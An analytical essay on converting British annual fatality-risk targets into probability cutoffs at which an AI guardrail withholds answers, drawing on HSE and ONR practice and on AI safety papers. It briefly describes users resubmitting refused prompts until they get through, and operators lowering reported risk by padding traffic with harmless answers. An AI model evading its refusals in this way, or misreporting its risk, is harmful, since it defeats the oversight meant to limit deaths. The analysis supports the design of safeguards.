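# Converting annual fatality-risk targets into refusal cutoffs for single AI answers

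## Annual risk targets and the rule for refusing an answer

Regulators of dangerous industries often set an annual target, the highest yearly chance of death they will accept for one person. In Britain the usual figure is one in a million. Researchers who design safeguards for AI have proposed a refusal cutoff for single answers. Before an AI system releases an answer, a predictor estimates the harm probability, meaning the probability that releasing the answer causes a defined harm that withholding it would not. The system withholds the answer if the estimate is at or above the cutoff. If the risks that the public tolerates from power stations and chemical plants are to guide what AI systems may release, the annual target must be converted into a refusal cutoff. No published work appears to carry out the whole conversion.

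An annual risk target cannot be used directly as a refusal cutoff, because the target limits risk per person per year and the cutoff limits risk per answer. Suppose a developer with an annual target of one in a million used the same number as the cutoff. If a billion users shared a trillion answers a year equally, each would receive 1,000. If each of those answers had a chance just under the cutoff of causing the user's death, the user's total risk would be about one in a thousand a year, 1,000 times the target. This example is not an estimate of real use, since most answers presumably carry almost no risk.

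### Individual risk and the British bands

Individual risk is the probability that a specified or typical person dies from a given hazard within a year. The most familiar criteria for it come from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, and began with nuclear power. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on how much risk to workers and the public was tolerable. HSE responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which drew a distinction, still used, between tolerating a risk and accepting it. Tolerating a risk means living with it for some benefit, confident that somebody is controlling it properly, and continuing to reduce it where possible, whereas accepting a risk means taking it "pretty well as it is".

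HSE later extended the scheme beyond nuclear power, and its *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) sets out the numbers that people now quote. A yearly risk of death is unacceptable above 1 in 1,000 for workers and above 1 in 10,000 for the public, who bear the risk involuntarily and for society's benefit. Below one in a million a year, the risk is "broadly acceptable" for both groups. HSE adds that the upper limits "rarely bite" because it derived them for the activities that are hardest to control, and most industries do much better. In 1999/2000, the yearly death rate was 1 in 21,438 for construction workers and 1 in 388,565 in the service sector.

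HSE justifies the figure of one in a million mainly by comparing it with background mortality. Averaged over a lifetime, a person's risk of death from all causes is typically about one in a hundred per year. An extra one in a million is one ten-thousandth of that, which HSE calls "extremely small". The increase is small even for young adults, whose background risk is much lower. The 1988 document put a 20-year-old British man's chance of dying within the year at roughly 1 in 1,100, so an added one in a million would raise it by about a tenth of one percent.

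HSE gives two supporting reasons. The first is that people already put up with risks of this size in exchange for ordinary benefits. For example, the 1988 document lists the risk of dying in a gas fire or explosion at home as about one in a million a year. The second is that some activities that carry such a risk also reduce the background risk. Electricity kills a number of people every year, and the individual risk is around one in a million, but it also heats homes and runs life-support machines. HSE judges that it saves many more lives than the number of deaths it causes.

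These are reasons for calling a single risk small, and they don't take into account how many such risks a person runs at once. A thousand separate hazards at one in a million each would add up to the limit for workers. The argument from electricity also works best where the people who bear the risk also get the benefit. HSE knew that this is often not the case, and in 1988 it gave the example of a dam, which endangers the people living near it while people further away share the benefits. It also observed that people demand far lower levels for risks that others impose on them than for risks they choose, which limits what we can infer from the risks people accept voluntarily.

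### Whose risk it is, and what the bands permit

The bands apply to a hypothetical person whom the assessor places in a fixed relation to the hazard, such as the person most exposed to it or someone with an assumed pattern of life. For a nuclear site, this might be a child who is always at home in the nearest dwelling, or someone who regularly eats the largest plausible amount of the local food most affected by discharges. Assessors usually need several such people to cover one hazard. UKOPA (2025), the association of Britain's onshore pipeline operators, likewise tells its members to assess individual risk for "hypothetical people at greatest risk", including people off the site.

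HSE has a practical reason for this convention. If employers had to consider only actual people, they could keep each worker's exposure short, and so their risk low, by periodically dismissing workers and hiring new ones. The hazard itself would be just as dangerous. Fixing an imaginary person's exposure in advance prevents employers from doing this.

An average can hide high risks to some people. Between 1994/5 and 1998/9, the yearly risk of death from domestic and other gas use, averaged over the whole population of Great Britain, was 1 in 1,510,000, which is below the broadly acceptable boundary. But some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks on gas heating, and their tenants, often young people, ran a much greater risk than the average. HSE responded with enforcement and publicity, and wrote that such concerns in effect "override averaged numerical considerations". The same problem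 could arise for an AI service with a billion users, because the easiest figure to compute is an average over all of them.

Meeting a numerical criterion does not give anyone permission to proceed, either. HSE describes its criteria as guidelines and says they are not "rigid benchmarks to be complied with in all circumstances". The legal duty is to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a guide for inspectors of major chemical hazards that HSE has since withdrawn, reduces this duty to two questions for the operator: what more could I do to reduce the risk, and why have I not done it? To justify not doing more, the operator must show that the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, not just that it is high.

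UKOPA notes that HSE does not define "gross disproportion". The withdrawn guidance does, however, mention a suggested ceiling of ten for the ratio of cost to benefit, and it values preventing one statistical death at about £1.65 million in 2008 money. An operator whose risk lay near the intolerable limit might therefore have to spend up to £16.5 million per expected death prevented. The required ratio falls as the risk falls. In the broadly acceptable region, the guidance assumes that further measures are not reasonably practicable if the operator follows good practice, but it adds that the operator should at least consider obvious and cheap ones.

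Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), has recently gone further in discouraging the use of the lower boundary as a goal. The consultation draft of its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) calls the one-in-a-million boundary the "regulatory focus level", below which inspectors should stop spending effort on a credible safety case. The draft warns that such levels "should not be viewed as targets or objectives" and that the framework has no legal status. "Annual target" is therefore a convenient but inexact name for what British regulators regard as a guide to where attention should go.

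In one setting, HSE uses the annual risk figure almost as a cutoff. When a planning authority asks about new housing near a chemical plant, HSE generally advises against a significant development if the hypothetical resident's risk of death exceeds ten in a million a year, and does not object on safety grounds if it is below one in a million. HSE looks more closely at cases in between. This is probably the nearest British precedent for a refusal cutoff. It works because HSE is judging one proposal at one place, and can say who would live there and which hazards might reach them.

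A cutoff for AI answers would be a switch of the same sort, based on much less information. The ALARP duty would still apply, so a developer who could halve the harm from released answers at trivial cost would still face the two questions, even if every answer had passed. All of this assumes that the risk can be estimated. When the likelihood of an event is highly uncertain, HSE assumes that the event will happen and concentrates on its consequences.

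### The "per plant-year" slip

Writers on AI have already borrowed these figures, in one case with a changed unit. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that AI companies should say how much risk is too much, and cites limits from other industries as models. Citing ONR, it reports that for British nuclear power the risk of death of a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 "per plant-year" and broadly acceptable below one in a million "per plant-year".

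ONR's own wording is different. In the 2014 edition of *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*, as revised in 2020, the two figures appear under Target 7, which concerns the risk of death "to a person off the site" from accidents at the site. They are given per annum and cover all the facilities on the site combined. A separate target for single facilities limits how often accidents may deliver radiation doses of various sizes. ONR calculates that a facility exactly at the upper limits of that target would give the most exposed person off the site a risk of about 1 in 100,000 a year. This is close to a plant-year figure, and it is ten times lower than the one Koessler and colleagues quote.

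It is a small slip, in a passing example, and their argument does not depend on it. It is still instructive, because the altered unit permits two misreadings that pull in opposite directions. If each plant may impose 1 in 10,000 a year, then someone living beside ten plants may face 1 in 1,000, and the limit has become ten times too lax. But a reader could also take "risk of death of a member of the public per plant-year" to mean the chance that anybody at all dies. Suppose 100,000 people live around a site and each carries a risk of one in a million. The expected number of deaths is then 0.1 a year. A reader who applied one in a million to the whole population's expected deaths would be imposing a limit 100,000 times stricter than ONR's. (Both examples are hypothetical.)

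AI offers many more chances to make this mistake, because it sounds natural to state a risk per model, developer, user, conversation or answer. If every model were allowed the full one-in-a-million risk, a person exposed to twenty models could face twenty times the target while every developer reported that it had complied. ONR's practice suggests starting with one person and adding up the risks from everything that can reach them. Operators often give each facility a quota, and ONR expects them to compare the sum of the quotas with the limit for the site.

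### The refusal rule in the Scientist AI proposal

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) clearly states the rule for withholding answers. The paper warns that AI agents, systems that pursue goals by acting in the world, may come to act against human interests. As an alternative, it proposes a "Scientist AI", which has no goals of its own and only estimates probabilities. The system's world model generates theories that could explain the available data. Its inference machine takes a question and a candidate answer and returns the probability that the answer is true.

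The design is Bayesian, which here means that the system weights each theory by its simplicity and its fit with the data, then averages the theories' predictions. Averaging matters for small risks because the leading theory may miss them. If a theory with 99% of the weight implies that an answer is harmless, and a theory with the remaining 1% implies a one-in-a-thousand chance of harm, the averaged probability of harm is one in 100,000, whereas the leading theory alone would give zero.

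Bengio and colleagues want to use such a predictor as a guardrail that checks outputs before they can affect the world. It could check the outputs of an AI agent, or of another copy of the Scientist AI that somebody was trying to misuse, for instance to design a biological weapon. Because rules in ordinary language are ambiguous, the guardrail first works out the plausible interpretations of a safety rule. It then estimates the probability that the proposed output violates the rule under at least one interpretation. If the output is an answer and that probability "exceeds a predefined threshold", the system does not provide it.

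They give no number for the threshold when they set out the rule. They call it "predefined" or "specified", and elsewhere refer to "our risk tolerances" without saying what those are. A later paper on this kind of predictor, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), makes the rule more exact by measuring the increase in risk relative to giving no answer, on a logarithmic scale of odds. It also adds a limit for the system as a whole, which it describes as "normatively specified", meaning that somebody has to choose the limit as an input to the mathematics. The gap extends beyond this research programme. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reviews unresolved problems in several areas, including how to set risk criteria and how to decide which risks to accept.

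Bengio and colleagues are designing a mechanism, so it would be unfair to fault them for leaving out the number. Computer scientists cannot decide for everyone else how much risk to run. HSE took the same view in 1988, when it wrote that final judgements about tolerability belong to the people who have to bear the risks. An annual target is an attractive starting point because a public body has already made such a judgement openly and after consultation, although this does not establish whether one in a million suits AI.

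A less obvious gap is the definition of harm. HSE's bands concern death, while the guardrail's estimate concerns the violation of a safety rule under at least one plausible reading, which could mean a death, an insult or a leaked password. Even if a predictor were perfectly accurate about violations, its estimates could not be compared with one in a million unless its operators first defined harm as a death, or as an event that causes a known number of deaths.

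### What a conversion has to supply

Converting an annual target into a cutoff for a single answer therefore requires further quantities. For a nuclear site, assessors can estimate most of the equivalent quantities from engineering, weather records and maps. For AI, it helps to assume round figures, chosen only for illustration: a target fatality risk of one in a million per person per year, 8 billion people, 1 billion users, 1 trillion answers a year, and one death per harmful event.

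Of these, the number of people exposed is the least straightforward. An answer can harm the user who asked for it, as when someone follows bad medical advice, but it can also kill people who never use the AI, as when a stranger obtains instructions for a weapon. An annual risk of one in a million per person amounts to 1,000 expected deaths a year if only users count as exposed, and 8,000 if everybody does. The larger total looks more permissive, although each person's limit is the same. It would be the wrong total to use if nearly all the harm fell on users, or on a small group of them. The conversion therefore needs one or more hypothetical people and a description of how answers affect them.

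The average harm permitted per answer is the harm permitted for the year divided by the number of answers. The annual target is fixed, but the number of answers depends on commercial factors and can change greatly within a year. If traffic grows tenfold, a cutoff that was right before could be too lax, even if nothing else about the system has changed.

Severity, the number of deaths expected if the harmful event occurs, connects a probability of harm to a probability of death. An answer that might lead to one poisoning and an answer that might help to start an epidemic could have the same probability of harm. Individual risk counts only one person's chance of dying, so a rare event that kills thousands can produce the same individual risk as frequent single deaths. HSE addresses this difference with a separate criterion for societal risk, the chance of many deaths in one event. It considers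 an accident at a major industrial site that kills 50 or more people intolerable if the estimated frequency exceeds one in 5,000 a year.

Finally, someone has to decide what share of the annual target AI may use and how to divide that share among AI providers. In the round figures above, AI answers get the whole one in a million, as if they were a single hazard under a single operator. With ten equal providers and nothing else changed, each would get a tenth of it.

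## How much harm an average answer may carry

Once these quantities have values, the rest of the calculation converts both the annual target and a year's answers into deaths per year. Both conversions are standard in risk analysis.

### Deriving the formula

If every member of a group has the same yearly chance of dying from a hazard, the expected number of deaths in the group each year is that chance multiplied by the number of people. *Risk Metrics*, a glossary from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, calls this the "potential loss of life". If T is the annual target, P is the number of people exposed and s is the share of the target that the answers may use, the limit for the answers is s·T·P expected deaths a year.

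If a system releases N answers a year with a mean harm probability of p, the expected number of harmful events a year is N·p. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) uses this product to project how often a language model will fail in service. If each harmful event kills D people on average, the answers cause N·p·D expected deaths a year. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three factors to compare AI companies' limits on dangerous capabilities. For each way someone might misuse AI, it multiplies the yearly number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtracts the harm expected without AI.

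The answers stay within the target if N·p·D is no greater than s·T·P. Dividing both sides by N·D gives the limit on the mean harm probability:

p ≤ s·T·P / (N·D)

The allowed average, in expected deaths per answer, is s·T·P/N. Dividing it by D, the number of deaths per harmful event, gives the allowed average probability that an answer causes such an event. The two figures are equal when each event kills one person. The table lists an illustrative value for each input and the assumptions behind it.

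| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value | What the value assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | Annual target: the highest yearly risk of death for one person | 1 in a million | The British "broadly acceptable" boundary suits AI |
| s | Share of the target that these answers may use | 1 (all of it) | No other provider or AI hazard needs any of it |
| P | People whom the answers could kill | 8 billion | Everyone alive runs the same risk |
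| N | Answers released in a year | 1 trillion | Traffic stays at this level all year |
| D | Deaths per harmful event | 1 | Harmful events kill people one at a time |

D has to be an average over harmful events, weighted by how likely each one is. If 99 in every 100 harmful events kill one person and the other kills 1,000, D is about 11.

Broadwater says that the projection of failures assumes independent answers, but the expected number doesn't need that assumption, because expected values add up whether or not the events are connected. If one flaw makes a thousand answers go wrong together, the average number of failures over many years can still be the same, but the failures will come in clumps.

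The definition of harm matters more here. Broadwater put 90 safety-related prompts to several models, 100 times each at the most predictable setting. Gemma 3N E4B answered when it should have refused in about 14% of its responses and produced almost no gibberish. GPT-OSS 20B produced gibberish in about 6%. Both the projected number of failures and the comparison between the models therefore depend on whether gibberish counts as a failure. Neither percentage can be used as p, because the prompts were chosen to test safety and the percentages measure missed refusals and gibberish rather than deaths.

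### The illustrative case

The target allows 8,000 expected deaths a year worldwide. Spread over a trillion answers, that is 8 expected deaths per billion answers, or one per 125 million. This limit applies to the average across all released answers and does not yet set a cutoff for any single answer.

The same limit can be stated as 8 in a billion, which sounds very strict, or as 8,000 deaths a year, which sounds very lax. In *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) explain that the chance that a given interaction with an AI system causes harm is usually low, but the chance that some interaction causes harm during the year is much higher, because it accumulates over people and time. They worry that providers will choose whichever description makes their system look safer, a practice they call "risk hacking".

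In the illustrative case, if harmful events occur independently, a system that exactly meets the target is virtually certain to cause at least one death in a year. An operator who reports the per-answer figure should therefore report the yearly total beside it.

### Harm to the user and harm to a bystander

For answers that mainly endanger the person who asked, it is easier to count one user's answers and leave out the population. If a user receives u answers a year, each with a mean probability q of killing that user, the user's yearly risk is almost exactly u·q. So q may not exceed s·T/u.

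For a user who gets 1,000 answers a year, the limit is one in a billion per answer. The main formula gives the same result if P is the one billion users rather than the world population, since 1,000 deaths spread over a trillion answers is one death per billion answers. For a heavy user who gets 10,000 answers a year, the limit needs to be one in ten billion.

The bystander's limit is eight times looser than the user's, even though any of the trillion answers might lead to a bystander's death, while a user is at risk mainly from their own 1,000. This is because each harmful event in this case kills only one person out of 8 billion, so a particular bystander is very unlikely to be the victim. A trillion answers shared among 8 billion people is 125 each, so a bystander runs the same risk as someone who receives 125 answers a year, each of which could kill only the recipient. The average user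 receives 1,000, which is eight times as many.

Heavy use also affects the two kinds of harm differently. If one person asks ten times as many questions, their own risk rises tenfold, but the risk to everyone else barely changes.

Users are also bystanders, so they face both risks. In *Risk Criteria*, a guide to practice in the oil, gas and petrochemical industries, Lewis (2007) adds up the risks to one person from every source, as ONR does. For the average user in the illustrative case, 1,000·q + 125·b must therefore stay below one in a million, where q is the mean probability that an answer kills its user and b is the mean probability that it kills a person drawn at random from the world.

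If a developer calculated each limit separately and used both in full, the average user would face an annual risk of two in a million. Splitting the target equally between the two kinds of harm would lower q to 0.5 in a billion and b to 4 in a billion. This would keep the average user within the target, but a user with 10,000 answers a year would still face a risk of 5.5 in a million, nearly all of it from their own answers.

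### What the average hides

If all 8,000 deaths fell among 100 million vulnerable people, perhaps people who are ill and rely on AI for medical advice, each of them would face a risk of 80 in a million a year. The worldwide average would still be one in a million, so the system would still meet its target under the formula with P set at 8 billion.

To hold each of these 100 million people to a one-in-a-million risk of death per year, the system could cause only 100 deaths a year among them, and the allowed average would fall from 8 in a billion to 0.1 in a billion. This is the same limit as for the heavy user, because a trillion answers shared among 100 million people comes to 10,000 each.

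HSE met this problem in gas safety, where the national average risk was low but didn't reflect the danger to some tenants. Its advice on building near chemical plants also allows for vulnerable people by using somewhat different criteria for schools, hospitals and old people's homes than for ordinary housing.

HSE's distinction between kinds of criteria explains why a regulator should care how deaths are distributed, even if the total is the same. A utility-based criterion compares the total benefit of a safety measure with its total cost. An equity-based criterion starts from the premise that every individual has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection, and usually sets a maximum risk that nobody may exceed. The annual target is an equity-based limit. Multiplying it by the world's population gives a total that doesn't show how much risk any individual faces, so the calculation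 no longer accounts for the right that justified the target.

Industry also seems wary of such totals. Lewis notes that potential loss of life is useful for comparing designs of the same facility, but that it is "extremely rare (unknown)" for organisations to set limits on it. The 8,000 deaths are best treated as a step in the arithmetic, which is valid only when everyone runs a similar risk.

The usual remedy is to start with a more exposed person. The level of exposure chosen can change the limit more than anything else in the calculation. Someone who asks for one answer a minute for 16 hours a day, every day, would receive about 350,000 answers a year, and keeping their annual risk to one in a million would require a limit of about 3 in a trillion per answer. If the same limit applied to everyone, the average user's risk would be about 3 in a billion a year, far below the target.

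This person has a close parallel in industry. NTNU defines a "localized individual risk" for someone who is unprotected and always present at one spot, and Lewis describes maps of the risk to a person who stays put 24 hours a day, 365 days a year. Such figures help in deciding where to put houses because they describe the risk at a place, regardless of who is there. An AI service has no obvious equivalent of a fixed place.

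HSE acknowledges the complaint that equity-based criteria often lead to decisions about worst cases "bearing little resemblance to reality", which overestimate risks and produce benefits at disproportionate cost. The hypothetical people it uses for nuclear sites receive only doses that are "realistically conceivable". It expects assessors to check afterwards whether the people really at risk fit the profile, and to consider stricter measures if they do not. For AI, this would suggest choosing a heavy but plausible user, then looking for real people who run a greater risk.

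A user who receives fewer answers can face a higher risk than one who receives more. In an invented example, a programmer receives 10,000 suggestions a year, each with a one-in-100-billion chance of killing them, so their yearly risk is one in ten million. A patient asks 50 questions a year about medicines, each with a one-in-ten-million chance of a fatal mistake, so their yearly risk is five in a million. Someone who looked for high-risk users by counting answers would pick out the programmer, who is well within the target, and miss the patient, who exceeds it. The limit of one in ten billion for a heavy user is based on the assumption that a heavy user's answers are as dangerous as anyone else's.

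### How the limit moves

The formula contains only multiplication and division, so a tenfold change in any input changes the limit tenfold. The next table shows the effect of changing one input at a time from the illustrative case, in which the limit on the mean harm probability is 8 in a billion.

| Input | Illustrative value | Limit with a tenth of the value | Limit with ten times the value |
|---|---|---|---|
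| Annual target, T | 1 in a million | 0.8 in a billion | 80 in a billion |
| Share of the target, s | 1 | 0.8 in a billion | Impossible: s cannot exceed 1 |
| People exposed, P | 8 billion | 0.8 in a billion | Impossible: too few people exist |
| Answers a year, N | 1 trillion | 80 in a billion | 0.8 in a billion |
| Deaths per harmful event, D | 1 | 80 in a billion | 0.8 in a billion |

A D of 0.1 means that one harmful event in ten kills somebody.

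Errors in several inputs multiply. If the number of answers and the deaths per event are each ten times higher than in the illustrative case, and the answers may use only a tenth of the target, the limit falls a thousandfold to 8 in a trillion. The target and the share of it that answers may use are policy choices, and an operator can count its own answers. The hardest inputs to know in advance are the number of people exposed and the deaths per event, which depend on how answers lead to deaths.

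The number of answers is the most certain of the five to change. Because the permitted number of deaths stays at 8,000, the limit per answer must fall as the number of answers grows. If that number doubled every year for ten years, the limit would fall about a thousandfold, to roughly 8 in a trillion. A system that exactly met the target at the start, and whose answers became no safer, would then cause about a thousand times the permitted number of deaths.

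The limits also depend on whether traffic grows through more users or more questions per user. If the number of users doubles and each still receives 1,000 answers, the limit on harm to users stays at one in a billion, because no user's exposure has changed. But the limit on harm to bystanders halves, because twice as many answers now put the same 8 billion people at risk. Those bystanders may get nothing from the extra answers. If the existing users each ask twice as many questions instead, both limits halve.

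An operator could also lower its average without making anything safer. Adding a trillion harmless answers, such as spelling corrections, would halve the mean harm probability and leave the number of deaths unchanged. This does no damage if the operator recalculates the limit, which also halves. But an operator that kept the old limit of 8 in a billion could cause 16,000 deaths a year and still report that it complied. Splitting each long answer into ten short ones would have a similar effect. N and p must use the same unit, and the operator needs to recalculate the limit whenever the unit or the traffic changes.

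### Micromorts and the fatal accident rate

Risk analysts compared yearly risks with risks per event long before anyone proposed doing so for AI. One unit they use is the micromort, a one-in-a-million chance of death. According to Scientific American's *The Creepy Calculus of Measuring Death Risk*, the engineer Ronald Howard coined the unit in 1980, and running a marathon carries a risk of about seven micromorts. In *Microrisks for Medical Decision Analysis*, Howard (1989) recommended using it to explain medical risks to patients. For scale, he put the risk from motor vehicles at about 270 micromorts per person per year.

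In these units, the annual target is one micromort a year, and the limit for an average user is a thousandth of a micromort per answer. Spiegelhalter and Pearson (2010) point out in *Understanding uncertainty* that a figure in micromorts means little without a unit of exposure, such as a mile, an operation or a day. A general anaesthetic carries a risk of about 10 micromorts per operation. Accidents, murders, suicides and other external causes killed 18,000 of the 54 million people in England and Wales in 2008, or about one micromort per person per day. The annual target therefore allows AI to add about one day's worth of that risk each year. Spiegelhalter and Pearson warn that such averages represent neither the reader's own risk nor a randomly chosen person's.

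Multiplying the risk per event by the number of events in a year gives the yearly risk, as it does for a user's answers. Using HSE's figures, Lewis calculates that 116 hang-gliding flights or 200 scuba dives in a year would expose someone to a risk of one in 1,000, the upper limit for workers. The same calculation works for the much lower level of one in a million, although neither Lewis nor HSE does it. At the rates HSE published in 2001, a person would reach that level after about 43 train journeys, 125 flights or 834 fairground rides. A single dive, at one in 200,000, carries five times that risk. The limit of one in a billion would make an AI answer slightly safer for its user than a fairground ride.

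Chemical engineers measured exposure in hours instead. In *The Quantitative Measurement of Process Safety*, a paper from the British chemical company ICI, Gibson defines the fatal accident frequency rate as the number of deaths per 100 million hours of exposure to a risk. A group of 1,000 people who each work 2,500 hours a year for 40 years works 100 million hours in total. Gibson gives a rate of 3.5 for the chemical industry of the time, which means that three or four of those 1,000 people would die in accidents at work. Staying at home had a rate of 3, travelling by car 57 and rock climbing 4,000.

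A yearly risk is the rate multiplied by the hours of exposure and divided by 100 million. For the chemical worker with 2,500 hours a year, this gives about 88 in a million.

The result depends on which hours count. In Gibson's table, the rate for driving covers only the hours spent driving, but the rate for being run over is averaged over a whole life. Suppose an AI user spends 100 hours a year on 1,000 answers and has a one-in-a-million chance of dying as a result that year. Over those 100 hours the fatal accident rate is 1, a third of Gibson's figure for staying at home. Over all 8,760 hours in the year it is about 0.011. Gibson tentatively suggested that a rate between 0.001 and 0.02 ought to cause the public little concern, so the whole-year figure would meet that standard and the 100-hour figure would not, although the user's risk is the same. Only the whole-year rate makes sense for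 bystanders, because an answer given to someone else can lead to a bystander's death at any hour.

Like individual risk, the micromort and the fatal accident rate don't reflect how many people die together. Gibson notes that, for a given population, one death every 100 years produces the same rate as 100 deaths every 10,000 years, and argues that if the first is acceptable, then logically the second should be too. The formula for the allowed average doesn't distinguish between these cases either. If every harmful event killed a million people, the limit on the chance of such an event would be 8 in a quadrillion per answer, and the system could cause one every 125 years on average.

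Many people would reject that even though the expected number of deaths is still 8,000 a year. Gasiola and colleagues call this the "blind spot" of expected risk, because when probability is multiplied by severity, an extreme harm can be classed as minimal just because it is unlikely. A larger D in the formula makes the limit per answer stricter, but only in proportion to the number of deaths. Anyone who thinks a million deaths at once are worse than a million separate deaths needs a separate criterion for societal risk.

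## From the allowed average to a refusal cutoff

Most answers presumably carry much less risk than the allowed average of 8 expected deaths per billion answers. Providing a synonym or summarizing a novel uses almost none of the risk budget, the 8,000 expected deaths the target permits in a year. That leaves room for a few answers to carry far more risk than the average. The refusal cutoff can therefore be much higher than the allowed average, but how much higher depends on how the risk is distributed across answers.

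### Adding up the risk of released answers

Suppose an operator knew the harm probability of every answer its system would give in a year if it refused nothing. The operator could sort the answers from safest to most dangerous and add up their expected deaths in that order. The cutoff belongs where the next answers would push the total over the budget.

To write this as a formula, let f be the distribution of harm probabilities over answers, so that the area under f between two probabilities is the share of answers that fall between them. N now counts all answers before any refusals, and D is still the number of deaths per harmful event. With a cutoff of c, the expected deaths a year from released answers are

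N · D · ∫₀ᶜ p · f(p) dp

The right cutoff is the highest c that keeps this total within the budget, s·T·P. The formula leaves out harm that takes several answers to produce.

The next table applies the formula to an invented distribution with four kinds of answer, in which each harmful event kills one person.

| Harm probability | Answers a year | Expected deaths | Running total | Running total with ten times as many one-in-100,000 answers |
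|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a trillion | 1 trillion | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 billion | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 million | 1,000 | 1,011 | 10,011 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 million | 10,000 | 11,011 | 20,011 |

Without a cutoff, the system would cause 11,011 expected deaths and exceed its budget. A cutoff of one in 1,000 withholds only the million most dangerous answers, about one in every million, and leaves 1,011 expected deaths.

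An operator who used the allowed average of 8 in a billion as the cutoff would refuse 1.1 billion answers and leave one expected death. That is about 1,100 times as many refusals, and it would prevent another 1,010 deaths. Most of the extra refusals would be of the billion answers that each carry a risk of one in 100 million, and withholding those would prevent only ten deaths, or one for every 100 million refusals.

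The low cutoff's one advantage is that it works for every distribution. If every released answer has a risk below 8 in a billion, their mean risk must be below that too. No higher cutoff can guarantee this. If all of a system's trillion answers had risks just under a cutoff of 9 in a billion, the system would release them all and cause nearly 9,000 deaths. A developer who knew nothing about f and wanted to be certain of meeting the target would have to use the allowed average as the cutoff and accept the refusals.

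Machine learning researchers have studied a similar problem, in which a classifier may decline to answer. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) defines the task as finding the rule that lets the classifier answer the most cases within a given risk limit. *Trusted Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) applies this to language models, with a limit such as a 5% error rate on the questions answered.

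Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, prove that the best rule for someone who knows the distribution of cases is a single cutoff, equal to the permitted average risk plus a constant that is never negative. Calculating the constant requires the full distribution. In the four-group example, the permitted average is 8 in a billion and the highest cutoff that works is one in 100, so the constant makes up almost all of the cutoff. Their limit applies to the mean risk of the released cases rather than the total, but the two limits are nearly equivalent here because the system releases almost every case.

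Their rule sometimes requires a random choice among cases exactly at the cutoff. In the example, withholding all the one-in-100 answers leaves 6,989 deaths of the budget unused, so the system could release about 70% of those answers at random and still meet the target. This would maximise the number of answers, but a regulator would be unlikely to allow it, because withholding these answers prevents one death for every 100 refusals and the ALARP duty would almost certainly require that.

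### What changes the distribution

In the last column of the table, the number of answers at one in 100,000 rises from 100 million to a billion. The cutoff of one in 1,000 now leaves 10,011 deaths and misses the target. The highest cutoff that works falls from one in 100 to one in 100,000, although the target, the population and the deaths per event are the same and traffic has grown by less than 0.1%.

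An operator who also knew the total risk still could not set the cutoff. If the original 11,011 deaths came evenly from all the answers, every answer would have a harm probability of about 11 in a billion, and any cutoff would release all of them or none. So the operator cannot derive a cutoff from an annual target without also knowing f, unless they accept the allowed average as the cutoff.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on the shape of f. It estimates how likely individual queries were to produce an unwanted response, such as instructions for making chlorine gas. Many queries had a small but non-zero probability, and much of the risk often came from the few with the highest probabilities. But the chance of getting at least one bad response could be high even when no single query was likely to produce one. These are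 probabilities of a bad response, not of a death, and a language model wrote the queries. The results suggest that an operator has to consider both the few most dangerous answers and the many slightly dangerous ones.

The distribution also changes over time. A more capable model might turn vague instructions for a weapon into usable ones, which would raise the probability of harm from answers to the same requests. Jones and colleagues note that hostile users may adapt their queries to the model, and that ordinary users may find new uses for it as its abilities grow.

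*False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) shows how such a change can make a cutoff fail, though in systems other than language models. Zhou and Wang studied detectors that identify faulty machines by sound or recognize AI-generated images, and that can decline to decide. They set each cutoff as high as an error budget allowed. Some of their methods added a statistical margin that should have kept the chance of exceeding the budget to 10%. These methods almost never exceeded the budget when the cases used to set the cutoff resembled the later ones. In simulations where the later cases came from different groups, they exceeded it in 9–30% of trials.

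The hardest groups caused most of the failures. At one cutoff for the image detector, fakes made up 0–2% of the accepted images for two image generators and 23–30% for two others. The detector exceeded its budget in every run where all three of the hardest generators were new to it, and in no run where at most one of them was new. For an AI service, the equivalent would be a new group of users or a new kind of request that had been too rare to affect the original calculation.

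Refusals also change the distribution, because people try again. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) examines requests for stories in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. When users sent a refused prompt again, it got through about 36% of the time for the average user. The rate may be very different for dangerous requests. But suppose everyone whose one-in-100 answer the system withheld tried again up to three times, with a 36% chance of success each time. About 74% would get the answer. That would add about 7,400 deaths to the original 1,011 and exceed the budget, even with the same cutoff.

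### When answers differ in benefit

A single cutoff is the best way to use a risk budget if every answer is equally useful and every harmful event equally severe. Suppose a system releases an answer with a harm probability of one in 1,000 and withholds one with a probability of one in a million. Swapping the two decisions would give the same number of answers and cause less harm. A single cutoff leaves no such swap to make. The proof by Franc and colleagues also assumes equal usefulness, since it measures success by the share of cases answered.

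Answers differ in how useful they are. Suppose a system's budget allows one more expected death. The system could release 100,000 medical answers, each with a risk of one in 100,000 and worth £10 to the person who asks, or a million jokes, each with a risk of one in a million and worth 10p. The medical answers would provide £1 million of benefit and the jokes £100,000, for the same expected harm. A uniform cutoff set between the two risks would release the jokes and refuse the medical answers.

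To get the most benefit from a fixed risk budget, the operator should rank answers by expected deaths per unit of benefit and release them, starting with the lowest, until the budget runs out. Each answer has its own cutoff on harm probability, proportional to the answer's benefit and inversely proportional to the number of people the harm would kill. An answer that is ten times as useful can have ten times the harm probability. If the harm would kill 1,000 people instead of one, the cutoff is 1,000 times lower.

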